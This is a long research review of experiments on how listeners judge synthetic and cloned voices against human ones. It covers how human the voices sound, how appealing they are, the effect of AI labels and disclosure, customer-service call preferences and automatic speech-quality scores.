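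Research on faces is further along. *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (2024) plots people's affinity for lifelike animated avatars against how realistic the avatars seemed. The points lie almost on a straight line (R² = .966), with no dip near the realistic end. If the valley can be absent for avatars, which fit Mori's idea more naturally than voices do, there is less reason to expect one for voices. But both ratings come from the same kind of questionnaire, so a halo effect may explain part of the correlation.

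Current voices may deviate from human speech in ways that the Cardiff distortions don't represent. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of scam phone calls, people often labelled voices as AI because they sounded "too smooth" or "too flawless", and took a stumble as a sign of a real speaker. A voice can therefore differ from human speech by having too few faults. These listeners were explaining why they judged a voice to be AI, though, and didn't say whether it made them uneasy.

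A voice that sounds fine might still seem eerie if its emotion doesn't suit the occasion, such as a cheerful delivery of sad news. Diel and Lewis leave this question open. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* calls this a possible "social uncanny valley" and cites an android that seemed eerier without an appropriate facial expression than with one. Five-second clips about a blue spot on a key can't test this, because no delivery would be inappropriate for them.

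*The Human Takes It All* proposes a more direct test, with a continuum of speech samples between an artificial voice and a human one. Blending the two in small steps is the obvious way to make one, and would fill the gaps in the older experiments. But Diel and Lewis point out that voices in the middle would be both unusual and hard to categorise, so a dip there would show that a valley exists but not which account explains it. Researchers at FSU Jena have funding until 2028 to study how the brain processes naturalness in human and synthetic voices.

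## Do AI voices that pass for human appeal as much as human ones?

The evidence so far suggests that AI voices that pass for human don't appeal quite as much as human ones. American listeners who didn't know that some of the voices they heard were synthetic took the synthetic ones for human almost half the time, but still found them less attractive. Newer voice clones pass for human much more reliably, but researchers have rarely studied how much people like them. In the experiment that comes closest, human readers still got better ratings.

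These results are hard to interpret because a voice can seem artificial for two reasons. Listeners may hear something machine-like in it, such as a monotone, or they may believe a machine produced it, however it sounds. Most rating experiments mix the two, because someone who hears a monotone will often also conclude that the voice is synthetic. Researchers can separate the two effects by playing the same recording to different people under different labels. In most such experiments, people responded less favourably to a voice when they believed it was AI.

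### Four actors and four synthetic voices

The attractiveness result comes from Bruder and colleagues, who took recordings of four actors, two men and two women, saying "Kids are talking by the door" in a calm, happy, sad and angry tone. They generated the same sentence with four voices from the companies Murf and Lovo, choosing the speaking styles closest to those emotions, such as "cheerful" or "furious". The 75 listeners rated all 32 clips for attractiveness and for how much they would like to interact with the person, and said which emotion they heard. The researchers waited until after these ratings to ask whether the listeners had suspected a computer and to have them sort the clips into human and AI.

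| | Actors | Synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness (1 to 7) | 4.28 | 3.45 |
| Wish to interact (1 to 7) | 4.10 | 3.49 |
| Listeners identified the source correctly | 85.6% | 55.2% |
| Listeners heard the intended emotion | 67.0% | 51.8% |

The synthetic voices scored lower than the human ones by 0.83 points on attractiveness and 0.61 on wish to interact, about 14% and 10% of the scale's range.

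Listeners gave higher ratings to voices that sounded happy to them than to voices with no clear emotion, whether the voice was human or synthetic, and lower ratings to voices that sounded sad or angry. Sounding angry lowered the human actors' ratings more than those of the synthetic voices. In the Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?* (2025), Bruder suggests that people may process AI voices much as they do human ones. Synthetic voices that sounded angry were the hardest to identify as AI, possibly because listeners expect a machine to sound unemotional.

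Listeners disagreed a lot, as the low alpha of .18 for attractiveness shows. The type of voice, the emotion, and the listener's age and score on a short questionnaire about autistic traits together explained only 11% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the individual listeners and clips to the model raised this to 60%. Many listeners probably preferred some of the synthetic voices to some of the actors. Older listeners were slightly keener to interact with every voice, by about 0.02 points per year of age. Over 40 years, that difference is larger than the gap between the actors and the synthetic voices.

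Bruder and colleagues generated the synthetic voices in December 2022, so the gap may be smaller for current ones. They also used a single sentence and only eight voices. The four human voices belonged to trained actors, who may well sound more attractive than most people, and four different speakers might have widened or narrowed the gap.

Many listeners probably also wondered, while rating the voices, whether a computer had generated some of them. When the researchers asked, 76% said they had suspected this, though the question itself may have prompted some of those answers. The model of attractiveness doesn't include this answer, so it doesn't show whether the 24% who had suspected nothing found the synthetic voices as attractive as the actors' voices.

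The paper also doesn't compare how each listener rated a synthetic voice with whether that listener later guessed it was human. If listeners found the voices that fooled them as attractive as the actors' voices, the whole gap could be due to the voices that didn't fool them. The researchers have published their data, so someone could check this.

### When a voice really passes

Overall, the listeners did much better than guessing, although they identified only 55% of the synthetic voices correctly. They called the actors human 86% of the time and the synthetic voices human 45% of the time. Someone who heard no difference would have said "human" equally often for both.

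Psychologists measure this ability with d′ (d-prime). It compares the share of human voices that listeners call human, $H$, with the share of synthetic voices that they call human, $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means listeners can't tell actor and synthetic voices apart. For the figures from Bruder and colleagues, d′ is 1.06 − (−0.13) = 1.19. Under the usual assumptions, a listener with this d′ who heard one actor and one synthetic voice would pick out the actor about 80% of the time.

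The percentages that Lavan and colleagues report for their generic voices and their clones, in two separate groups of listeners, give these results:

| Synthetic voices | Recordings called human | Synthetic voices called human | d′ | Expected success in picking the person from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murf and Lovo (Bruder and colleagues) | 86% | 45% | 1.2 | 80% |
| Generic ElevenLabs (Lavan and colleagues) | 81% | 41% | 1.1 | 78% |
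| ElevenLabs clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 62% | 58% | 0.1 | 53% |

Lavan and colleagues averaged the d′ of individual listeners instead, and got 1.30 for the generic voices and 0.10 for the clones. When they played all the voices to a third group of listeners, they again got a value near zero for the clones, but reported 2.93 for the generic voices. That figure doesn't fit the paper's percentages. Listeners called 72% of the real people's voices and 39% of the generic voices human, which implies a d′ of about 0.9.

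By this measure, the voices that Bruder and colleagues tested were about as easy to spot as generic ElevenLabs voices. Listeners sometimes mistook Bruder's voices for human, but as a group they did not pass. The clones did pass, so they are the better test of whether AI voices that pass for human are as appealing as human ones.

Some other systems' clones don't pass for human. *Finding the Human Voice in AI* tested three cloning systems, and only the ElevenLabs clones matched the original speakers for naturalness. Clones from the open-source system XTTS-v2 did no better than human speech with 70% of its pitch variation removed. All three systems were near the top of a public ranking in October 2024, so a good ranking then didn't guarantee that a clone would sound human.

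Listeners also mistake some real people for AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, listeners heard eight AI clips and eight recordings of people, and most labelled six of the AI clips human and five of the human clips AI. The researchers had added stumbles and breathing to some of the AI clips, while several of the people spoke in a monotone. A well-directed synthetic voice can evidently sound more human than a person reading flatly, but 16 clips are too few for the exact numbers to mean much.

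Lavan and colleagues asked listeners how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded, before telling them that some of the voices were AI. They didn't ask how much listeners liked the clones, but trustworthiness was one of the best predictors of liking in *The Human Takes It All*, so it gives a rough indication. On a scale from 0 to 100, the clones scored 58.9 for trustworthiness and the real people 57.1, which was not a significant difference. The generic voices scored significantly higher than the real people they were compared with (57.9 against 53.8), although they sounded clearly less human. Both kinds of AI voice also sounded more dominant than the human voices.

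The choice of human speakers is a likely reason these results look better for AI than the attractiveness ratings do. Bruder and colleagues used actors, while Lavan and colleagues used young adults reading sentences for a speech database and removed their breaths and hesitations. ElevenLabs designs its generic voices for jobs such as advertising and narration, so they may have sounded more professional. In related work, Lavan and colleagues found that listeners rated clones as warmer and more competent than recordings of the same kind of speaker, but only when they didn't know the person. When they knew the person, their ratings depended on how much the clone sounded like the real voice.

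*The label effect in speech perception*, by Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues, comes closest to a general rating of appeal for clones of this quality. In the study, 200 people rated short excerpts from novels, read by human speakers or by clones made with ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2, the same model Lavan and colleagues used for theirs. Overall, listeners rated the human voices more positively than the clones, although the labels the researchers attached to the excerpts also affected the ratings.

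A clone can therefore be almost impossible to identify in one test and still be less appealing in another. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the material may be the main reason. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences from a standard reading passage about rainbows, which need little expression. Fiction needs much more, so listeners may enjoy a clone less if it reads a little too evenly, even when they wouldn't identify it as AI. Kipp and colleagues used only a few voices, so their choice of readers could also explain the difference.

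### What listeners still hear

Janniek Wester and Pauline Larrouy-Maestri of the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt looked more closely at why some voices sound less human. The institute's *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes how they wrote 16 short German sentences, such as "The boy gave his father a hat". They made three more versions of each, one with the word order changed, one with words replaced by similar-sounding invented ones, and one with both changes. Eight people and eight text-to-speech voices spoke every version.

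Forty German speakers rated the text-to-speech voices as less human than the people, and the two groups of voices differed measurably in sound. Wester and Larrouy-Maestri report in *Perception of Humanness Is Affected by Speech Content* that the differences included how pitch and loudness rose and fell over the sentence. The listeners also rated the altered sentences as less human than the normal ones, even when a real person was speaking. Listeners therefore judge how human a voice sounds partly by what it says. A voice assistant that talks nonsense will probably sound more like a machine for that reason alone.

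Wester and Larrouy-Maestri then repeated the ratings with 40 German, 40 Spanish and 40 Turkish speakers. The changes to the sentences made no difference to listeners who knew no German. They could still generally tell people from machines, but they rated the synthetic voices as more human than the German speakers did. This supports the suspicion that the non-native listeners in Baird's experiment were too generous to the synthetic voices. A company that tests a German voice on people who don't speak German will therefore overestimate how well it passes.

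Neither of these experiments measured liking, but the timing of the brain's response makes it plausible that listeners hear a voice as human before they judge its appeal. In a conference talk, Wester, Scharinger and colleagues (2026) reported that ratings of humanness correlated with brain activity from 78 milliseconds after a voice began, about as early as for physical traits and earlier than for social traits. Listeners could therefore use humanness in judging a voice's appeal, but the order alone doesn't show that they do.

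Fan and Liu, in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, identify a more specific cue. Thirty-eight people in China heard Mandarin sentences in five emotions, spoken by humans and by a text-to-speech model called Seed-TTS. On a seven-point scale, they rated the human speech about 5.5 for naturalness and the synthetic speech about 4. The study also measured jitter and shimmer, the tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, which are unavoidable in human speech. Clips with more jitter and shimmer sounded more natural, with correlations of about .73 and .76. This is consistent with the complaints about voices that were "too smooth". It doesn't prove that roughness makes a voice sound human, because human speech has more of it but also differs from synthetic speech in other ways.

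*Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* reports ratings from 40 listeners, who scored every clip on 16 scales. The clones sounded less human and less appealing than the people they imitated, and also faster, more nasal and closer to standard Mandarin. Their pitch matched that of the real speakers in doubtful statements, but in confident statements the real speakers had a noticeably higher pitch (d = 0.66).

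The researchers used a statistical method to reduce the 16 scales to a few broad dimensions. The largest, social appeal, mostly reflects how attractive, animate and pleasant a voice sounds. Human speakers scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on it than AI voices. When the researchers divided the clips into three groups by vocal expressiveness, their second dimension, the human lead in appeal grew from 0.90 among the least expressive clips to 1.41 among the most expressive.

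The researchers attribute this pattern to listeners treating AI voices as outsiders. The experiment can't test this explanation because they didn't vary what listeners believed about the voices. The clones' lower pitch in confident statements gives some support to the other explanation, that this system was worse at sounding lively. The word "expressiveness" may also mislead, since this dimension depends mainly on how fast and loud a voice sounds, and the clones already sounded faster than the people. Good delivery can still make AI voices more appealing. On the single attractiveness scale, a more confident tone helped the clones more than the real speakers (0.83 versus 0.61 points per standard deviation of confidence). Listeners in the American experiment also liked synthetic voices more when the voices sounded happy.

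### The same recording with a different label

There is fairly good evidence that a label alone makes a voice less appealing, though only one of the experiments here, by Kipp and colleagues, measures something close to appeal. They labelled some excerpts correctly and others falsely. Recordings labelled "human" got higher ratings than those labelled "AI-generated", whether the voice was human or AI. AI voices labelled "human" even got higher ratings than human voices labelled "AI-generated".

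That last result also shows which effect was larger. Write $AH$ for the average rating of AI voices labelled human and $HA$ for that of human voices labelled AI, with $HH$ and $AA$ for the two honest combinations. The effect of the label and the effect of the real source are

$$\text{label} = \frac{(HH + AH) - (HA + AA)}{2}, \qquad \text{source} = \frac{(HH + HA) - (AH + AA)}{2}$$

Subtracting the effect of the source from the effect of the label leaves $AH - HA$, the appeal of AI voices labelled human minus that of human voices labelled AI. The difference was positive, so the label must have mattered more than the source. For clones of this quality, labelling a voice as AI reduces its appeal more than using a clone does, at least with these listeners and these few voices. Older listeners reacted less to the labels, but previous experience with AI voices made no difference.

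Other experiments measured trust or behaviour. In the second experiment by Fan and Liu, 53 people heard voice messages in short scenarios, such as a colleague criticising a project or somebody asking for a donation. The researchers told 26 of them that every message came from a person and 27 that every message came from an AI, but both groups heard a mixture of the two. People who were told the messages came from a person trusted the speaker 1.16 points more on a seven-point scale and felt 1.25 points more empathy. They were also more willing to donate, and their willingness to follow the speaker's advice was about 15 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

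The label made the most difference to trust when the speaker sounded angry (d = 1.37) and the least when the speaker sounded happy (0.57). This fits the idea that people don't expect machines to have emotions. An angry voice seems human when nobody has said what it is, but especially untrustworthy when people think a machine is angry with them. The groups were small, though, and every listener came from the same university. Fan and Liu also asked how natural the voices sounded but don't report whether the label changed the answers, so it's unclear whether people who believe a voice is AI also hear it as more artificial.

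In the radio survey that Coats reported, listeners who reacted badly after learning that a voice was AI mostly complained about trust, not how it sounded. One wrote that "it feels like the station is lying to listeners". Others were impressed that an AI could sound so natural, and one would accept it for short commercials but not for a presenter. These people disliked the use of AI in that role, or the feeling that the station had hidden it.

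Telling listeners that a voice is synthetic does not always make them respond to it less favorably. *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue* (2024) describes an experiment that used text-to-speech to replace the voices of people telling personal stories, to protect their identity. Some listeners who did not know this found the voices scripted or unemotional, and one thought the story was mostly made up. Those who did know made more comments about hearing real emotion. The researchers suggest that knowing the reason may have led some listeners to lower their standards for how expressive the voice should be. These listeners also knew that the story came from a real person, whereas the label "AI-generated" usually suggests that no real person is behind the voice.

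In the *Digital Lyrebirds* experiments, people played an investment game in which they decided how much money to entrust to a partner who might return a share of the profit. They trusted an AI partner more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice, and the researchers found no evidence that telling them it was an AI reduced this effect. People who hear their own voice from a partner can probably tell that it is synthetic without being told.

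Results outside speech also suggest that a label's effect depends on what people expect. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes an experiment in which people liked human-sounding classical music less when they thought an AI had composed it, while the same label didn't consistently reduce their liking for electronic music. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that an AI label on written political messages made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, even though nearly 95% of those who saw the label believed it. People can be persuaded by an argument without liking its author, so this result doesn't contradict the voice experiments. An AI label may also reduce the appeal of a voice more than that of a text, because listeners naturally imagine the person speaking.

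All these labels describe the voice as artificial or human. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) proposes an experiment in which the label instead describes a clip as coming from a trusted source, to test whether such a claim can override what people hear.

### Telling people on the phone

The largest effect of disclosure comes from an older field experiment. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, who were randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't reveal they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

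Because the chatbot was just as competent after the announcement as before it, Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to people's prejudice against machines. This is strong evidence that belief matters, but little evidence about appeal, since a customer might find a voice pleasant and still refuse to buy from a machine. The size of the effect is also out of date, because it was smaller among customers with previous experience of AI, and far more people have that experience now than in 2019. The effect was also smaller when the chatbot disclosed its identity later in the call.

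Companies are still working out how to tell callers they are speaking to an AI without putting so many of them off. Grabe and Lübke (2025, *Justification for AI Use*) registered a trial in which some callers to a fully automated service line hear an extra sentence about why an AI is answering. They plan to measure whether fewer of these callers hang up or end up with a human agent.

Other field experiments compare AI callers with human ones, with mixed results. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, although human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI callers were substantially worse than people at getting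 borrowers to repay late debts. Replacing a person with an AI changes the voice, the conversation and the listener's beliefs at once, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the voice or the label.

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested disclosure and humanlike speech separately in a field experiment with a Chinese platform that calls truck drivers to offer them freight. They randomly varied how the platform's chatbot spoke to 11,000 drivers. The response rate fell by about 11% when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine, and rose when it used humanlike features such as interjections. The 11% drop is far smaller than the loss in the 2019 sales calls, but this doesn't show that people have come to mind machines less, because drivers who make their living from such loads have more reason to respond to any caller than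 customers who receive an unexpected sales call.

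## Can listeners prefer a voice that sounds less human?

Listeners can prefer a voice that sounds less human, at least when both voices are synthetic. In a 2026 experiment with customer-service calls, listeners would rather have talked to some commercial voices than to others they thought sounded more human. The evidence that people prefer synthetic voices to real ones is weaker, since the best-liked system only matched the human recordings. Older studies mostly found that people liked an obviously synthetic voice about as much as a human one.

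### One set of calls, two questions

*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* reports an experiment by Jeffrey Girard and four colleagues at Fluid Concepts Research in San Francisco. They suspected that a bored or curt agent might sound more human than an enthusiastic one, but that customers might still prefer the enthusiastic one.

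The words came from ToolTalk, a collection of role-played calls in which actors improvised as customers and as agents of airlines, banks, hotels and similar businesses. The researchers took 120 replies of 8 to 30 words from 97 actors playing agents. Six commercial systems, from Cartesia, Deepgram, ElevenLabs, Google, OpenAI and Rime, spoke the same words. Each system contributed eight voices, half of them female, and the researchers matched the voice's sex to the actor's when they knew the actor's sex. The systems received only the text, with no information about the conversation or instructions about tone.

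Every clip, including the actors' recordings, then went through a simulated telephone line, which removes sound below 300 Hz and above 3,400 Hz. This hides some differences in audio quality but leaves the timing unchanged and mostly preserves the melody, so listeners had to judge largely by the delivery.

In each trial, a listener heard the customer's previous turn and then two agents giving the same reply. One randomly chosen group answered "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and the other "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" Both groups heard the same pairs, so any systematic difference in their choices should come from the question. In one study, 455 people compared the systems with each other, and in another, 199 people compared each system with the actor's original recording. All the listeners were native English speakers living in the United States, and nobody told them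 which agents were human.

### Turning choices into strengths

A simple count of wins would mix up the quality of a system with the quality of the voices it happened to contribute and the tastes of the people who happened to hear them. Girard and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like chess ratings. It gives each competitor a strength, $\beta$. As *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) sets out, the logarithm of the odds that competitor $i$ beats competitor $j$ is the difference between their strengths:

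$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \beta_i - \beta_j$$

On the humanlikeness question, Rime's strength was 0.75, where an average system's is 0. Its odds against an average system were therefore $e^{0.75} \approx 2.12$, or 2.12 wins for every loss, which gives a 2.12 / 3.12, or 68%, chance of winning. Google's chance against an average system was 33%, which corresponds to a strength of −0.71. The gap between the two is 1.46, so in a direct comparison, listeners should pick Rime as the more human about 81% of the time.

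In the researchers' version, a clip's strength is the sum of four parts: the system, the voice, the clip itself and the listener's liking for that system. The model also allows for people who tend to pick whichever agent they hear first. The system's part is an estimate for a typical voice and a typical listener.

### The winner depends on the question

These are four of the systems' chances of winning against an average system:

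| System | Sounds more like a real person | Listener would rather talk to it |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

The changes for Rime, Deepgram and Google were statistically significant, but the one for ElevenLabs was not. Cartesia came first on preference and was nearly tied with Rime on humanlikeness, while OpenAI came last on both.

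The Bradley–Terry formula converts these numbers into predicted win rates for pairs of voices. ElevenLabs should beat Rime only 33% of the time on humanlikeness, but 62% of the time when listeners choose whom to talk to. Google should beat Deepgram 29% of the time on humanlikeness and 59% on preference. In both pairs, listeners would rather talk to the voice that sounds less human. The exact percentages are uncertain because they are calculated from rounded figures and the researchers didn't test individual pairs. The Google and Deepgram reversal is more reliable because both systems moved significantly between the two measures.

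The difference between the answers to the two questions isn't just a result of people answering one of them more carelessly. Careless answers would pull every system towards 50%, which means multiplying all the strengths by the same number. The researchers tested this explanation and rejected it (p < .001). Rime's strength fell from 0.75 to about −0.04 while that of ElevenLabs rose from 0.04 to 0.45, and no single multiplier can produce both changes.

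Humanlikeness and preference still agreed to some extent. Their rank correlation across the six systems is between .5 and .6, depending on how one treats the near-tie at the top. It was .96 for Baird's thirteen German voices, but those ranged from a 1974 synthesiser to a real man, and any two measures of quality will agree better over that range than among six commercial products sold in the same year.

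As shown earlier, the choice of voice within a system also matters a lot. Deepgram's voices had a standard deviation of 0.84 on the humanlikeness scale, so listeners should judge a voice one standard deviation above Deepgram's average to be more human than a voice one standard deviation below it about 84% of the time. With only eight voices, Deepgram's average strength is uncertain by about 0.3, so its 55% could easily have been 48% or 62% with a different eight. This uncertainty matters less for the change between the two questions, because both groups heard the same voices.

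### Systems against people

The systems averaged 19% against the actors for humanlikeness and 36% for preference. No individual system came near 50% for humanlikeness, but Cartesia reached 49% for preference, with a confidence interval from 42% to 57%, so listeners had no clear preference between its voices and the actors'.

Careless answering is harder to rule out here. The rise from 19% to 36% is a move towards 50%, which careless answering would produce. The same would happen if people agreed less about whom they would like to talk to than about who sounds human. The researchers report no test of proportionality for this study. I would therefore put more weight on the changes in rank between the systems than on the narrower gap between the systems and the actors.

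The choice of speakers probably helped the systems too. Companies presumably pick stock voices that people like, whereas the 97 actors were there to play a role convincingly, and some may have had unremarkable voices. If so, the 49% may partly reflect good voices making up for less human delivery. Listeners in the American attractiveness experiment, who rated one voice at a time, still preferred the actors to the synthetic voices, but those synthetic voices were from 2022.

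### Automatic scores failed on both questions

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers often use neural networks trained on large collections of human ratings to predict listeners' judgments. Girard and colleagues tried three: UTMOS, its successor UTMOSv2, and NISQA. Clips with higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 scores were less likely to win on humanlikeness, and NISQA scores did not predict which clip would win. None of the three predicted preference. All three scored the actors below all six systems, although listeners found the actors the most human. The results were the same for clips that had not gone through the telephone filter.

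Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, give a good idea of what such programs miss. They damaged Japanese speech in controlled ways and compared the ratings of 15 native listeners with the predictions of six programs. Most of the programs tracked noise, clipping and heavy compression well. Accent errors were another matter. Japanese words have a pattern of high and low pitch, and the wrong pattern can change the meaning. The researchers flipped the pattern in some phrases of synthetic speech:

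| Phrases with flipped accents | Listeners' average rating (1 to 5) | UTMOS | UTMOSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.56 |
| 10–20% | 3.19 | 3.43 | 3.62 |
| 80–90% | 2.16 | 3.47 | 3.61 |

Listeners deducted nearly two points, but the programs' scores hardly changed. Most of the programs also gave higher scores to speakers with lower voices, while the listeners' scores did not depend on how low the voice was. The failure may be partly due to language, since none of the programs were trained on Japanese speech.

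But the problem also exists in English. *Beyond Naturalness* tested four such programs on 860 synthetic clips in which three linguists had marked ten kinds of error. The programs picked up inserted glitches, but none reliably detected mispronounced sounds, stress on the wrong syllable or a break in the wrong part of a sentence. General AI models that accept audio did no better overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected many pronunciation errors when it was also given the transcript. But when the researchers asked for a separate score on each kind of error, two of the four models gave nearly every clip full marks.

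Programs trained mainly on older voices are probably a poor guide to current ones. *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (2025) found that UTMOS agreed well with listeners on a collection of older systems and notably less well on a newer, higher-quality one. Training on older voices could also explain the wrong-way result in the customer-service study. The bad voices in the older collections were noisy and uneven, so a program could learn to favor clean, even speech over improvised human speech, which is uneven.

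The scores sometimes partly agree with listeners. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), UTMOS scores had rank correlations of .24 to .51 with listeners' ratings of foreign-accented synthetic speech. At that level of agreement, a developer who kept only the highest-scoring voices would often keep the wrong ones.

### Speed, pauses and pitch

Girard and colleagues also measured seven features of each clip's delivery, such as speaking rate and number of pauses. Clips with faster speech won more often on both questions, and clips with more pauses between clauses won less often. Clips with more pitch variation, or with pitch that fell more steeply on the last word, won more often when the question was whom to talk to.

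Most of these associations were similar for the two questions. The only clear difference was in pitch variation, which mattered more for preference. When a clip had one standard deviation more pitch variation than its rival, its odds of winning were multiplied by a factor about 1.25 times as large on the preference question as on the humanlikeness question. If the extra variation had no effect on humanlikeness, so that the clip won half the time on that question, it would win 56% of the time on preference (1.25 / 2.25). A change as large as Google's would take about three standard deviations of extra variation, so listeners must have been reacting to other things as well.

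It makes sense that a lively melody would help an agent more than it helps an imitation of a person, because real people often sound flat on the phone. But people don't always prefer the liveliest voice. In *I Know You're Listening* (2025), people choosing among three voices for a robot helper rated the "Emoji" voice as the most expressive but preferred the "Pleasant" one, and one participant found the Emoji voice a bit sassy. A voice with little pitch variation can also be fairly pleasant, as in the experiment by Ross and colleagues.

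The result for speed conflicts with research on human agents. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Speaking Slower Influences Consumer Behavior* describes five experiments and an analysis of hundreds of service calls, in which slower speech made customers more satisfied. In the calls, slowing from 5.22 to 4.63 syllables per second was enough to raise satisfaction. Jonah Berger, one of the researchers, thinks a slower reply suggests that the agent is thinking about the customer.

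The most likely explanation for these conflicting findings is that listeners prefer a moderate speed. When Takagi and colleagues sped up and slowed down the same recordings, ratings were highest at a moderate speed and fell when the speech was faster or slower. Penn State's *Hey Siri* also reports that a moderate speed works best for digital assistants. The synthetic agents may have been slower than the best speed and the human agents faster. The kind of listener could also matter. A customer with a lost booking might benefit from an agent who takes time over the reply, but someone comparing two 14-word clips does not.

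### How far the customer-service result goes

The experiment covers one kind of conversation, in one language, with listeners from one country. The systems also read dialogue that people had improvised. A real voice agent usually speaks text from a language model, which may be wordier or more formal, and it might sound better or worse reading that text. The researchers also deliberately left out the instructions about tone that developers can give some systems.

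More importantly, the listeners only overheard the calls. Bruder and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which people talked to a chatbot with Amazon's Alexa voice. They noticed when the voice became more expressive, but it didn't change how human or likeable they found the bot. Expressiveness did affect the ratings of outside observers who judged the same conversations. If that holds generally, pitch variation may matter less to callers than to people in listening tests.

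Humanlikeness and preference are linked to some of the same prosodic features, which is another reason not to treat them as separate tastes. Removing unnecessary pauses, for example, would probably improve a voice on both. The two conflict only after the easy improvements have been made, when a choice that makes an agent livelier doesn't also make it sound more human.

### Is a natural voice necessary?

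One older study, *Is natural necessary?* (Abdulrahman and Richards, 2022), did put people into a conversation. In it, 118 people talked to an animated female adviser about reducing their study stress. Half heard a recorded woman and half heard text-to-speech. People found the synthetic voice eerier, but they liked and trusted the adviser about equally and reported a similar sense of being in contact with her. The researchers conclude that synthetic speech "can deliver equivalent benefits" even if people prefer a human voice.

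Later work cites this study for conflicting claims. Bruder and colleagues list it among studies in which older synthetic voices did consistently worse than human ones. The student thesis *The effect of different voices in robots* (van Ruijven, 2025) cites it as finding no significant difference. Each summary gives half of the result, since the voice did worse on eeriness but the adviser did not do worse on likeability.

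The tables in *Is Natural Necessary?* also make "equivalent benefits" look too strong:

| Measure | Recorded voice | Text-to-speech |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the adviser (co-presence) | 2.88 | 2.84 |
| Trust | 2.95 | 2.85 |
| Adviser's benevolence | 3.25 | 2.87 |
| Stress before and after | 7.24 to 5.64 | 6.51 to 5.86 |
| Intention to join a study group, before and after | 2.15 to 2.42 | 2.05 to 2.54 |

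Co-presence and trust were indeed similar for the two voices. But people thought the adviser with the human voice had more goodwill towards them, and I calculate from the published averages and spreads that this difference is just about significant. Stress also fell much more with the human voice, though that group started out more stressed and so had further to fall. After I correct for this as well as the published statistics allow, the human voice still has an advantage of about 0.7 points, which is unlikely to be chance. However, intentions to change improved slightly more with the synthetic voice for all four behaviours the researchers asked about.

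The voice probably mattered less than it would on the phone, because the adviser's words also appeared as subtitles and she had a face with moving lips. According to the published peer reviews of *Is Natural Necessary?*, the researchers chose a basic Microsoft voice called Hazel, partly because better ones could come close to a human voice. One reviewer objected that the paper never defined what made a voice robotic. Another asked why each person met only one version, and the researchers answered that impressions of one voice could carry over to the next. That was a sensible choice, as it was in the Linz experiment. With 59 people per group, though, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. It is good evidence that an eerie voice needn't ruin an adviser, but it doesn't show that the two voices worked equally well.

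### Other cases where the less human voice held its own

Studies often find no difference between listeners' ratings of human and synthetic voices. In their review *Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2022), Abdulrahman and Richards describe an experiment by Dickerson and colleagues in which people found a virtual patient's synthetic voice unnatural but quickly got used to it, and rated the patient as just as intelligent as one with a human voice. Dickerson and colleagues recommended a human voice only for characters that have to express emotion.

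Do and colleagues found that both men and women trusted a virtual human significantly less when it had a neural voice than when it had human speech. With an older, more mechanical synthetic voice, only the men trusted it significantly less. But only about 13 women and 13 men heard each voice, so the women may also have trusted the older voice less without the study detecting it.

Outside the customer-service calls, the clearest example I know of is *Let voice assistants sound like a machine* (Im, Sung and colleagues, 2023). According to van Ruijven, people in that study preferred the synthetic voice when the assistant was doing a functional task.

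## Does the answer change with the speaker's body, the job and the listener?

People mostly prefer the better voice, whatever body it comes from. In one early experiment a human voice made a robot eerier, but later experiments with animated characters, robots and smart speakers give little reason to think that a robotic body needs a robotic voice. The job seems to matter more, because a humanlike voice helps most in jobs that people consider social. Listeners differ a great deal, but most of the reported differences between men and women, or between younger and older people, disappear or reverse in other samples.

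### When the voice doesn't match the body

Most listeners in the experiments so far heard a voice without seeing a speaker. Robots and game characters have visible bodies, and even a good voice may not suit them. Mitchell, Szerszen and colleagues tested this in *A mismatch in the human realism of face and voice produces an uncanny valley* (2011). They showed people a robot and a real person, each speaking in either a human or a synthetic voice. The robot with the human voice and the person with the synthetic voice seemed eerier than the matched pairs.

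This agrees with *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, which concludes that a character can become eerie when some of its features are more realistic than others, for example when a humanlike face has artificial eyes. If the same is true of voices, giving a robot a more human voice could make it less appealing.

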